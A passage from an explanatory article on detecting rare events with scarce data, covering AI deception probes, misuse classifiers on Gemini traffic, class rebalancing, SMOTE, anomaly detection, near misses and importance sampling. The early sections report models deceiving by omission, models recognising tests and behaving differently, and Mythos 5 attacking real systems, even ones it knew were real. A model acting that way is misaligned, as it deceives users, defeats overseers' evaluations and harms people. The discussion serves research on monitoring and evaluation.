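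Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that the probes are broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle, and many misled by omission or euphemism. In one scenario, a religious leader asked whether donation shipments were safe. The answer labelled deceptive disclosed, in nearly the same words as the truthful answer, that explosives had passed through undetected. The probe gave the two answers almost equal scores, which seems reasonable.

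Some of the misses may therefore be labelling errors. But models that nobody has told to lie may well mislead subtly, just as real falls are often softer than staged ones. A probe that detects only blatant lies would still miss most of the deception it is meant to find.

### A 1% false alarm rate

McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect conversations in which a bad answer could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They used GPT-4o to write training examples in varied tones, lengths and languages, then removed those that GPT-4o rated ambiguous and those whose label could be guessed from a word such as "minor". The probes for Llama-3.3-70B had an average area under the ROC curve above 0.91 on six other datasets, only one of which was synthetic.

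GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probes may have learned its criteria for high stakes. Human reviewers largely agreed with its labels, but the team had again dropped the ambiguous cases, which probably made the test easier. Single words could still cause false positives. The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but no longer flagged it once the team deleted "emergency".

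With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. Half the test conversations were high-stakes, so about 98% of the conversations it flagged at that threshold would be high-stakes.

Suppose a probe caught 43% of conversations containing serious misbehaviour and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. If a company's models handled a million conversations a day, 100 of them with serious misbehaviour, the probe would catch 43 and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 234 would be real. Even if it caught all 100, only about 1% of alarms would be real. At five minutes per alarm, staff would need more than 800 hours to review each day's alarms.

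McKenzie and colleagues accept that such a probe couldn't work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They suggest using it to choose conversations for a more expensive model to check. If the second model also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, independently of the probe, about 100 false alarms a day would remain. The real number would probably be higher, because a second classifier is more likely to flag a harmless conversation if the first one did. Anthropic's search also had two stages, and its first scan flagged about 1.9% of the transcripts.

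### Probes on user traffic

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes tests of probes on samples of real user traffic. The findings helped Google deploy probes in its Gemini models. These probes look for users seeking help with cyberattacks, not for deception by the model. The table compares four of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team prompted to classify each request.

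| Classifier | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
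| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to give the most weight. Probes trained only on short prompts missed most attacks that hid a harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. Adding long prompts to the training data solved the problem, but training then took 22 times as much compute. The selected probe avoided most of that increase by scoring short stretches of text and using the highest score.

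Testing only on short prompts would have revealed none of this. At a million ordinary requests a day, the selected probe's 0.7% false alarm rate would still mean 7,000 false alarms a day. The miss rates are less certain than the false alarm rates because security experts put together the short attacks and the team constructed the long prompts, and real attackers may write differently.

Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds by giving the false alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate. This weighting can still treat a miss as the worse error, because attacks are much rarer than ordinary requests. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the weighting would imply that missing an attack is about 1,000 times as bad as flagging an ordinary request.

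### When is a model deceiving anyone?

Experts can usually judge whether a request asks for help with a cyberattack. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples needed to test a deception detector. Such a detector should target strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Smith et al. doubt that existing examples qualify.

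The behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. A model trained to give Alice wrong answers seems closer to the opossum. Researchers would have to vary the situation to find out whether the behaviour depends on what the other person believes.

The model may also be role-playing. In one dataset, it is given the role of a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

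A prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief, Gemini was honestly mistaken when it claimed to be Qwen.

Labels can differ even on the simpler question of whether an answer is misleading. When Hollinsworth and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 200 answers under two sets of instructions, it labelled 23.5% deceptive under one set and 30.0% under the other. The labels differed for 27 answers. A person judged nine of these deceptive, eleven truthful and seven ambiguous.

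One response is to detect statements the model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. Such statements are easier to produce, but role play and changed beliefs cause the same problems. A model can also mislead people without saying anything false, as many of the spontaneous lies did.

Another way to label examples is to use the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for 2025 models, which usually wrote down any complicated plan to deceive. But this method labels unwritten deception as honest, so it can't test whether a detector finds the cases that a reader of the text would miss. It may also become less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

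Probes might also generalise from crude lies to strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody can check it without trustworthy examples, and the results on spontaneous lies are a reason to doubt it.

The most convincing reply is to label what a model does instead of what it intends. An attack on a real person's computer is harmful whether or not the model planned it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. AISI has used this approach for cheating in tests and checked its monitor against cases that people found by hand, but it still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. A detector of harmful actions would be much easier to test, though it might raise the alarm only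 after a deceptive model had begun to act.

### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, expected to learn little about Claude Opus 4.6's alignment without substantial further work because early versions were so aware of being tested.

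A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has done so. Anthropic looked for internal signs that a model was treating a situation as a test and that this influenced a choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic reported little about how recognising tests changed the model's behaviour.

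The 96% alone doesn't show that a test is worthless, because a model might consider the same possibility just as often in ordinary use, or consider it without behaving differently. The test's value depends on how much the model's behaviour changes when it believes the stakes are real.

A model that recognises a test may produce different answers and activations than it would in real use, somewhat like a volunteer who knows a fall is coming and moves differently from someone who trips at home. If all the deceptive examples come from contrived scenarios and all the honest ones from ordinary conversations, a probe might learn to detect contrived scenarios instead of deception.

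Volunteers can produce examples of falls by falling on request, but a test meant to elicit misbehaviour from an AI model may produce no examples. If the model detects signs of a test, it may behave perfectly, leaving researchers with no positives and an underestimate of how often it misbehaves. A deceptive model might also have a reason to hide its behaviour from the people testing it, a problem that doesn't arise in fall detection because older people aren't trying to fool the sensor.

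A volunteer also knows that the fall is staged, while a model has to guess whether a situation is a test and can be wrong. In the four incidents Anthropic found, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the AISI incident in simulation, Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were not real. A mistaken belief that a situation is a test can therefore make a model more dangerous.

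Researchers can put a model in the same situation many times, which they can't do with a real fall. This let Järviniemi and colleagues check whether the mistaken belief explained the attacks. It did not fully explain them, because Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

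## Rebalancing the data, or learning only what is normal

Most of the detectors described so far had few real events to learn from. Two popular methods try to address this without collecting more events. Rebalancing gives the recorded events more influence during training. Anomaly detection needs no recorded events for training, because the program learns what ordinary data look like and flags whatever is different.

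### Giving rare events more influence

Suppose a training set has 20 falls and 19,980 ordinary movements, so 0.1% of the examples are falls. Random undersampling keeps the falls and 20 randomly chosen ordinary movements, and discards the other 19,960. Random oversampling keeps everything and repeats randomly chosen falls until there are as many falls as ordinary movements, so each fall appears about 999 times.

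Class weights leave the data alone and change the loss function to

$$-w_1\,y\log f(x)-w_0\,(1-y)\log\{1-f(x)\}.$$

With $w_1=999$ and $w_0=1$, each fall counts as much as 999 ordinary movements. This has the same effect on the average loss as repeating every fall 999 times.

Focal loss, which researchers developed for finding objects in images, sets the weight of each example according to how well the model already classifies it. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the loss is

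$$-(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t,$$

where $\gamma$ is often 2. For an ordinary movement with a score of 0.1, $p_t$ is 0.9, and the extra factor cuts the loss to a hundredth. For a fall with the same score, $p_t$ is 0.1, and the factor cuts the loss by only 19%. The fall's loss is 22 times that of the ordinary movement under cross-entropy and about 1,770 times under focal loss, so thousands of easy movements no longer drown out a few hard examples. But a mislabelled example is also hard to classify, so focal loss emphasises labelling errors too.

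### SMOTE

The synthetic minority oversampling technique, or SMOTE, creates new events between the recorded ones. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted 34,416 works that cite the 2002 paper that introduced it. For falls, the procedure is:

1. Pick a recorded fall, $x_i$.
2. Find the five other falls with the most similar measurements.
3. Pick one of those five at random, $x_j$.
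4. Draw a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and create a synthetic fall at $x_i+\lambda(x_j-x_i)$.
5. Repeat until there are enough falls.

Suppose one fall had a peak acceleration of 2.4 g and tilted the trunk by 60°, and a similar fall had a peak of 3.2 g and a tilt of 80°. If $\lambda$ is 0.25, the synthetic fall has a peak of $2.4+0.25\times0.8=2.6$ g and a tilt of $60+0.25\times20=65°$.

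Detectors tend to miss soft falls, but SMOTE can't create a fall softer than the softest in the collection because it places every synthetic fall on a straight line between two recorded ones.

Some points on the line may also be physically impossible. The midpoint between a forward fall with a tilt of 70° and a backward fall with a tilt of −70° is a person standing upright. The problem is worse with raw signals. If two recordings each have a single 3 g impact, one second apart, and otherwise stay at 1 g, their average has two 2 g impacts.

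Theory also gives reason to doubt that synthetic events are better than copies of real ones. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) derives upper limits on the error of classifiers trained on rebalanced data. The limit for SMOTE has an extra term of roughly $N_1^{-1/d}$, where $N_1$ is the number of real events and $d$ the number of measurements. With 100 falls and two measurements, this term is 0.1. With 20 measurements it is 0.79, and halving it would take about a million times as many falls. An upper limit doesn't prove that SMOTE will do worse on a particular dataset, but the paper's experiments supported the theory. *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling* (Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to SMOTE. It proves error guarantees for one family of classifiers trained on SMOTE's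 output and uses them to give advice on tuning.

Developers have to split the data before they resample, whatever method they use. Otherwise copies of the same fall can end up in both the training and test sets, or a synthetic fall in the training set may be partly made from a fall in the test set. Intharah and colleagues estimate from a random sample of 300 applications of SMOTE that 37% make this mistake.

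### How 0.1% becomes 50%

Balancing the training data changes what a score means. Let $\pi$ be the base rate in use, $p$ the true probability that a movement is a fall, and $q$ the probability that an otherwise perfect classifier would give it after training on balanced data. Then

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the base rate $\pi$ is 0.1%, balancing the data multiplies the predicted odds of a fall by 999. When a movement's signal is equally typical of falls and ordinary movements, the true probability that it is a fall is the base rate of 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. After balancing, the predicted odds are 1 to 1, so the classifier gives the movement a 50% probability of being a fall.

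The correction reverses the calculation:

$$p=\frac{\pi q}{\pi q+(1-\pi)(1-q)}.$$

A score of 90% becomes 0.9%, 99% becomes 9%, and even 99.9% becomes only 50%. This correction is another form of King and Zeng's intercept adjustment. It works for undersampling, oversampling and class weights that balance the two classes, if the developer knows the base rate where the detector will be used. It is only approximate for SMOTE, because synthetic falls are not distributed exactly like real ones. Focal loss distorts probabilities differently, so it needs a different correction.

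Developers often balance their data because the original classifier almost never predicts the event. Xia and Klusowski explain this with an example in which one measurement follows a bell curve in each class. Suppose the average for falls is three standard deviations higher than for ordinary movements, and a million movements include 1,000 falls. With a threshold of 0.5, the best possible classifier for each kind of training data gives these results:

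| Training data | Falls caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 211 | 72 |
| Balanced | 933 | 66,700 |

Both classifiers rank every movement in the same order, despite the apparent improvement from balancing. Lowering the first one's threshold from 50% to 0.1% would give exactly the results in the second row. Elkan's theorem implies that balancing here amounts to treating a missed fall as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who balances the data out of habit lets the rarity of falls determine that ratio, although the two are unrelated.

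Xia and Klusowski argue that practitioners implicitly want a classifier that performs well in a balanced population. That may be true of many practitioners, but a fall alarm has to work in a population where almost no movements are falls.

### Does rebalancing improve the ranking?

In simulations, balancing the training data did not help logistic regression models tell the classes apart. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) compared models trained on the original data with models trained after undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. The median area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model separates the classes, was not higher after balancing in any of the 24 simulated settings.

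Calibration was much worse. When 1% of cases were events, the balanced models typically overestimated the odds of an event by a factor of at least 90, close to the factor of 99 expected from the change in base rate. Adjusting the intercept removed this error. But oversampling and SMOTE also made the probabilities too extreme, perhaps because many near-identical events make weak evidence look strong. Adjusting the intercept can't correct that. Undersampling often lowered the ROC area, especially when there were few events and many inputs. With about 25 events, 25 non-events and 24 inputs, ordinary logistic regression sometimes failed to find a solution.

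The same study used data on 3,369 women with tumours in or near the ovaries, 20% of which were malignant. A model trained on the original data caught only 31% of the cancers in the test set at a threshold of 0.5, with a specificity of 96%. Balancing the data or lowering the threshold to 0.192 raised sensitivity to 69–75% and lowered specificity to 74–78%.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested only logistic regression, and no events rarer than 1%. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, extended the comparison to eight kinds of model and ten medical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Events made up 1.9% to 34.9% of cases. Balancing typically changed the ROC area by 0.01 or less, usually for the worse, and generally made the probabilities less accurate. SMOTE sometimes hurt performance substantially, lowering the ROC area from 0.84 to 0.73 in one model for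 undiagnosed diabetes.

The one clear gain was in predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised a random forest's area under the ROC curve from 0.88 to 0.91. However, its area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The ranking therefore improved overall but probably got worse among the highest-scoring cases, which matter most for a continuous alarm.

Andersen and colleagues tested only fully balanced data, and a milder adjustment might do less harm. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* describes two other studies that report benefits. In one, a diverse mixture of resampling methods improved the detection of rare deaths after surgery. In the other, resampling improved the apparent ranking of some algorithms but often made them predict too many events.

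Much of the published support for SMOTE comes from people proposing new versions of it. Intharah and colleagues found that new methods beat the original in 79% of the decided comparisons in the papers that introduced them. They also found that independent studies report smaller gains when the classifier is strong and its threshold is tuned. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025) reports that modern classifiers often do about as well without rebalancing as with SMOTE.

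Rebalancing still has uses. It can shift the built-in threshold of an algorithm that returns only a yes or a no, and stabilize a neural network's training by putting events in every batch. Simple classifiers seem to benefit from it more than strong ones. Undersampling saves computing time when there are far more easy negatives than the classifier needs, and Xia and Klusowski cite a report from Meta in which it worked well. In each case, the developer can correct the probabilities afterwards. A fair test compares rebalancing with a classifier trained on the original data, using a threshold chosen to give missed events and false alarms the same relative weight.

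### Adding knowledge along with the balance

Three projects from 2026 went beyond standard rebalancing by using other information about the events.

#### Relabelling drone flights

In *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring*, Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect when a drone was flying dangerously close to an obstacle. They cut 1,498 simulated flights into short windows and labelled a window unsafe if the drone came within 1.5 metres of anything. The training data had 76 safe windows for each unsafe one.

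Experts had also marked some flights as erratic, for example because the drone kept changing direction. The team trained one network to score how erratic each window was. It then converted the scores of the safe windows to $z$, the number of standard deviations above their average, and relabelled each of these windows as unsafe with probability

$$\max\{\tanh(z-3),\,0\}.$$

A safe window at $z=3$ therefore keeps its label, while one at $z=4$ has a 76% chance of being relabeled "unsafe". The relabeling changed about 1,450 windows, more than were originally labeled unsafe. The team then trained a second network on the new labels to detect unsafe windows, and tested it against the original labels.

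| Training labels | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Some safe windows relabelled | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Part of the gain in F1 may come from raising more alarms, which a lower threshold could also do. But the area under the precision-recall curve covers all thresholds, so its increase shows that the ranking improved too. None of 14 other rebalancing methods, including SMOTE and undersampling, gave a higher F1 than the original labels. Class weighting was barely tested, because the chosen setting gave both classes almost equal weight.

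The relabelled windows help explain the improvement. The drone came within 1.9 metres of an obstacle on average in these windows, compared with 10.9 metres in the other safe windows, so the method had found near misses and used them as positives. It could find them because the experts' labels contained information that the safety labels lacked. A developer without expert labels would need another source of that information.

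The team's second test involved a four-legged robot that sometimes got stuck in a forest, and used strong horizontal acceleration as a sign of erratic movement. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.52, and some standard methods also helped. This test had only 22 unsafe windows, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

#### Finding faulty emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking occasionally engages too late or for no reason. Engineers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto wanted to find these cases among the thousands of activations recorded each day. In *Learning to Annotate Delayed and False AEB Events*, Hao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 hand-labelled activations, with 50 correct ones for each late one and each needless one. They set the classifier's thresholds to catch 90% of each kind of fault and measured precision.

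| Method | Precision, late braking | Precision, needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 44.2% | 45.7% |
| Focal loss | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| SMOTE | 45.9% | 44.1% |
| Undersampling with several classifiers | 33.8% | 32.1% |
| Average of several networks | 49.8% | 48.6% |
| The same, with tailored synthetic events | 56.5% | 55.3% |
| The same, with suspect labels removed | 60.1% | 59.7% |

Focal loss and SMOTE made little difference, and undersampling made things much worse. The team used knowledge of how the braking system works to create tailored synthetic events. They imitated late braking by taking a correct activation and moving the obstacle closer to the car, and needless braking by moving the obstacle out of the car's path or deleting it. They also copied the movements of the car and obstacle from real faults into other traffic scenes. Adding one synthetic event for each real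 one worked better than adding two.

Removing suspect labels helped because about 1% of the activations labelled "correct" were really faults. With a ratio of 50:1:1, that is one hidden fault for every four labelled ones. If the test labels contain the same errors, some of the classifier's apparent false alarms were real faults, and its true precision was higher than 60%.

Raising precision from about 44% to 60% roughly halves the number of false late-braking alerts. This is valuable for engineers reviewing recordings, but the task is much easier than raising an alarm from continuous driving, because the data included only moments when the car braked, and each kind of fault made up about 2% of them.

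#### Screening synthetic crash records

A synthetic event may resemble the wrong class, so Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, tried to keep only credible synthetic records. They wanted to predict injuries from reports of 1,477 crashes involving automated vehicles in the United States, of which 109 caused minor injuries and 32 caused moderate or worse ones. They produced extra injury records with a generative model and assessed them using three kinds of classifier trained only on real crashes. The best version of this filter kept records that the classifiers confidently assigned to the intended class and that lay close to other data.

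This raised the share of minor-injury crashes that the final model recognised from 12% to 18%. Each test set held only about 33 such crashes, so the gain was about two crashes per test. The team also chose the best of 16 versions by their test results, though all 15 versions that screened the records had a higher balanced accuracy (the average sensitivity across the three classes) than the one that didn't. The model recognised none of the crashes with moderate or worse injuries. Only about 22 of these were available for training, which may have been too few for either the generator or the classifiers judging its output.

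The braking project got much better results from synthetic events, perhaps because its engineers could specify what makes braking late or needless. Generated videos of falls also helped somewhat by adding outdoor scenes that the staged collections lacked. A generator trained only on 22 severe crashes has no similar source of new information.

### Measuring distance from normal

An anomaly detector avoids the shortage of events by learning only from ordinary data. One of the simplest methods measures how far a new movement is from the average ordinary movement, taking into account how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. This is the Mahalanobis distance, named after the statistician who proposed it. Its square is

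$$D^2(x)=(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where $x$ is the list of measurements, $\mu$ is their average in ordinary data and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. The developer estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from ordinary recordings, computes $D^2$ for each new movement, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

With two measurements, the formula becomes

$$D^2=\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

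Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the distances of the two measurements from their averages, in standard deviations, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Suppose the peak acceleration of ordinary movements averages 1.6 g with a standard deviation of 0.3 g, the tilt of the trunk averages 20° with a standard deviation of 10°, and the correlation is 0.6. For someone who drops into a chair with a peak of 2.8 g and a tilt of 30°, $z_1=4$ and $z_2=1$, so

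$$D^2=\frac{16-4.8+1}{0.64}\approx19.1.$$

If ordinary movements follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the chance that one exceeds a threshold $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$. With 30 movements a day, one false alarm a month means a chance of one in 900, which gives a threshold of 13.6. The table applies this threshold to five invented movements.

| Movement | Peak | Tilt | $D^2$ | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
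| Bending down quickly | 2.2 g | 40° | 5.0 | No |
| Stamping while upright | 2.2 g | 0° | 20.0 | Yes |
| Sitting down heavily | 2.8 g | 30° | 19.1 | Yes |
| Hard fall | 3.4 g | 60° | 36.3 | Yes |
| Sliding slowly down a wall | 1.75 g | 30° | 1.0 | No |

Bending and stamping are equally far from the average on each measurement separately. Bending scores lower because acceleration and tilt usually rise together, so stamping, a strong jolt without tilt, is more unusual. The detector catches the hard fall even though it was trained on no falls. But it raises a false alarm when the person sits down heavily, and it scores the slow fall as one of the most ordinary movements of the day.

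### Unusual and dangerous are different things

Both mistakes come from the assumption that dangerous events lie where ordinary data are sparse. Let $p_0(x)$ be the density of ordinary movements at $x$ and $p_1(x)$ the density of falls. To catch the most falls at a given false alarm rate, a detector should flag the movements with the highest ratio $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$. An anomaly detector uses only $p_0$ and flags the movements for which it is lowest. The two rules agree if falls are spread evenly over all possible measurements, so that $p_1$ is constant, or if $p_1$ increases as $p_0$ decreases.

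Sitting down heavily breaks the assumption because both $p_0$ and $p_1$ are low. The slow fall breaks it because $p_0$ is high, meaning that many harmless movements produce similar measurements.

Adding more examples of heavy sitting to the ordinary data would stop the false alarm, but it would also make the detector miss some falls. Suppose the new examples double the standard deviation of the peak acceleration to 0.6 g and change nothing else. The score for sitting down heavily then drops from 19.1 to 4.1. But the score for a moderate fall, with a peak of 2.8 g and a tilt of 50°, also drops, from 16.6 to 9.1, and the detector misses it. A supervised classifier trained on examples of both heavy sitting and falls could learn to tell them apart by tilt.

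Extra measurements can make a slow fall look unusual. Lying still on the hall floor at noon is unusual however gently the person got there, so a sensor that measured height and stillness might catch the fall. But to choose these measurements, the developer has to know what kind of event the detector should find. Each added measurement also creates new ways for a harmless movement to look unusual.

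The drone and robot data include similar cases. Ayotunde and colleagues point out that a drone can fly erratically at a safe distance from every obstacle, or fly smoothly much too close to one. A robot can stumble about while making progress, or be stuck and hardly move. The experts' labels for erratic and unsafe flight had a correlation of 0.89. The correlation between the network's erratic-flight scores and the safety labels was only 0.45, so unusual behaviour was a useful sign of danger but a poor replacement for safety labels.

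#### Why network security turned to known attacks

Sommer and Paxson made a broader case against anomaly detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on detecting attacks on computer networks. Researchers had studied anomaly detectors for years, yet the systems organisations used mostly looked for signatures of known attacks. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its examples than at finding something new. A spam filter, for instance, learns from many examples of both wanted and unwanted messages.

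They gave several reasons why network security was especially difficult. Ordinary traffic varies enormously, so harmless oddities are common. Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. An analyst alerted to unusual traffic still has to find out what happened and whether it matters, a problem they called the semantic gap. Good test data were also scarce. They recommended starting with a narrow, clearly defined threat and working out why a particular measurement should reveal it.

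Much of this applies to fall alarms, because daily life is varied and it helps a carer little to know only that a movement was unusual. It applies less to a machine that runs under steady conditions. The bearing detector by Jamil and colleagues compared each bearing's vibration with its vibration when healthy, and almost any lasting change was worth investigating.

#### Comparisons with supervised models

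Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets in *ADBench*. No method that learned without labels was clearly better than the others of its kind. When only 1% of the anomalies had labels, most methods that could use those labels beat the best method that learned without them. But when the team constructed anomalies of one particular type, the best label-free method for that type could beat even fully supervised methods. Anomaly detection can work very well when its assumption fits the events, but the developer may not know in advance whether it does.

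One percent of a large collection may still be more events than a fall researcher has, so the result doesn't show what to do with two or three real falls. The drone study provides a comparison closer to a safety alarm. Superialist, an earlier detector of unusual flight behaviour, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.475 for unsafe windows, slightly worse than guessing, while an ordinary supervised network scored 0.939. The comparison puts Superialist at a disadvantage, because its developers had evaluated it on whole flights, whereas the drone study used short windows and defined danger by the distance to an obstacle.

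#### The threshold still needs real events

Ordinary recordings are enough to set the false alarm rate. Ten people wearing the sensor for 30 days would make about 9,000 fall-like movements, and a threshold that ten of those movements exceed would give each person about one false alarm a month. Setting the threshold this way is safer than relying on the bell curve, because real movements probably include more extreme values than it predicts. The recordings have to be free of unnoticed falls, since a few would widen the range that the detector accepts as normal.

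But ordinary recordings can't show how many falls the detector will miss at that threshold. Two detectors that use different measurements could each give one false alarm a month while one catches 90% of falls and the other 20%. Their scores on ordinary movements would not show which was better. Staged falls could show this only if they resembled real ones. The rebalancing projects also needed labelled events for this purpose. Hao and colleagues used real faults to find thresholds that would catch 90% of them, and Ayotunde and colleagues used labelled unsafe windows to decide how many safe windows to relabel.

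## Getting more information about real events

The drone and braking projects did better than standard rebalancing because they used information that was not in the labelled events. In the drone project, much of that information came from near misses, which are usually far easier to collect than the events themselves.

### Near misses

To find near misses (dangerous situations that ended without harm), a developer needs a rule that a computer can apply to a recording. In traffic, the rule often uses time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed or direction. A car that is 12 metres behind a truck and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.2 seconds. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) counts a time to collision below 1.5 seconds as a near miss if no collision followed.

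Near misses are more common than crashes because drivers in dangerous situations usually avoid crashing. If they avoid it in 999 of every 1,000 such situations, there are 999 near misses for each crash. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that even SHRP2, a very large American study of everyday driving, recorded few crashes compared with near misses.

The ratio of near misses to collisions depends on the rule that defines a near miss and on how researchers choose the situations. In the truck study, 300 simulated runs sampled to find failures included nine collisions and only ten near misses. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 3 seconds would count more runs as near misses, though the driving would be no more dangerous.

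#### The Michigan study

Researchers at the University of Michigan trained an automated vehicle's driving software on near misses as well as crashes. They generated both in simulation, where near misses were about 1,000 times as common as crashes. In tests at Mcity, the university's test track, this training improved the vehicle's "safety performance" by 90%, according to Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*.

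Michigan Engineering does not explain how the team measured safety performance. The 90% figure could mean fewer crashes or a better score on some other scale, so it is hard to compare with other results. Henry Liu, one of the two researchers who described the curse of rarity, says training on failures alone leads to a "seesaw problem", in which fixing one fault brings out another. A near miss, unlike a failure, also includes a manoeuvre that worked.

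That benefit is specific to driving software, which has to choose an action. An alarm classifier labels events, and the right label for a near miss depends on the alarm's purpose. A near miss is a negative example for a crash detector but a positive one for a system that warns of danger. The Michigan result therefore doesn't show that near misses would improve an alarm by close to 90%.

#### Do near misses and crashes have the same causes?

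Near misses are good substitutes for crashes only if both start in the same way. Many probably do, since half a second of braking can decide whether two cars collide at a junction.

Other crashes have no near-miss counterpart. In four of the truck study's nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, so a better reaction at that point could not have turned them into near misses. A driver who falls asleep doesn't brake, so a rule based on hard braking won't detect that driver's narrow escapes. Similarly, someone who trips may recover many times before falling, but someone who faints has little chance to recover, so a collection of near falls would contain many trips and few faints.

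Counting near misses can make the more dangerous of two systems look safer. Suppose one fleet of vehicles has 1,000 hard-braking near misses and one crash per million miles. A second fleet often fails to detect pedestrians in dark clothing, so it brakes less often and has 400 near misses but three crashes over the same distance.

Self-reported near misses add further uncertainty. *Smartphone-Based Detection of Potentially Critical Cycling Manoeuvres for Proactive Cycling Safety Assessment* describes earlier classifiers that learned from cyclists' reports of near misses and did worse when applied in another region. The roads differed, but cyclists' ideas of what counts as dangerous may have differed too.

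A developer who has a few real events can check how much near misses help by training one detector with near misses and one without, then testing both on the real events. If the developer has no real events, it seems safer to treat near misses as evidence about only some of the ways an accident can begin.

### Simulating rare events without distorting their frequency

A simulator can produce as many crashes as a developer wants, but once crashes are made common, their rate in the simulator no longer shows how often they really happen. Importance sampling recovers that information by weighting each simulated crash.

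Let $x$ describe everything that happens on a simulated trip. Write $P(x)$ for its probability in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ for its probability in a simulation that the developer has made more dangerous. If $\mathbf{1}_A(x)$ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the crash rate in ordinary traffic is

$$P(A)=E_q\!\left[\mathbf{1}_A(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\right]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}_A(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

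where the $n$ trips come from the dangerous simulation.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, and the vehicle under test crashes on a tenth of those trips. Its crash rate is one in a million, so 50 crashes would take about 50 million ordinary trips. If the developer instead makes cut-ins happen on half of all trips, 1,000 trips include about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of $0.00001/0.5=0.00002$. The weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 trips gives the original crash rate of one in a million.

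The weight has the same function as the ratio of real to staged falls in the formula for correcting a staged test. Nobody knows that ratio for falls, but a simulator's developer can calculate the weight because the program sets both probabilities.

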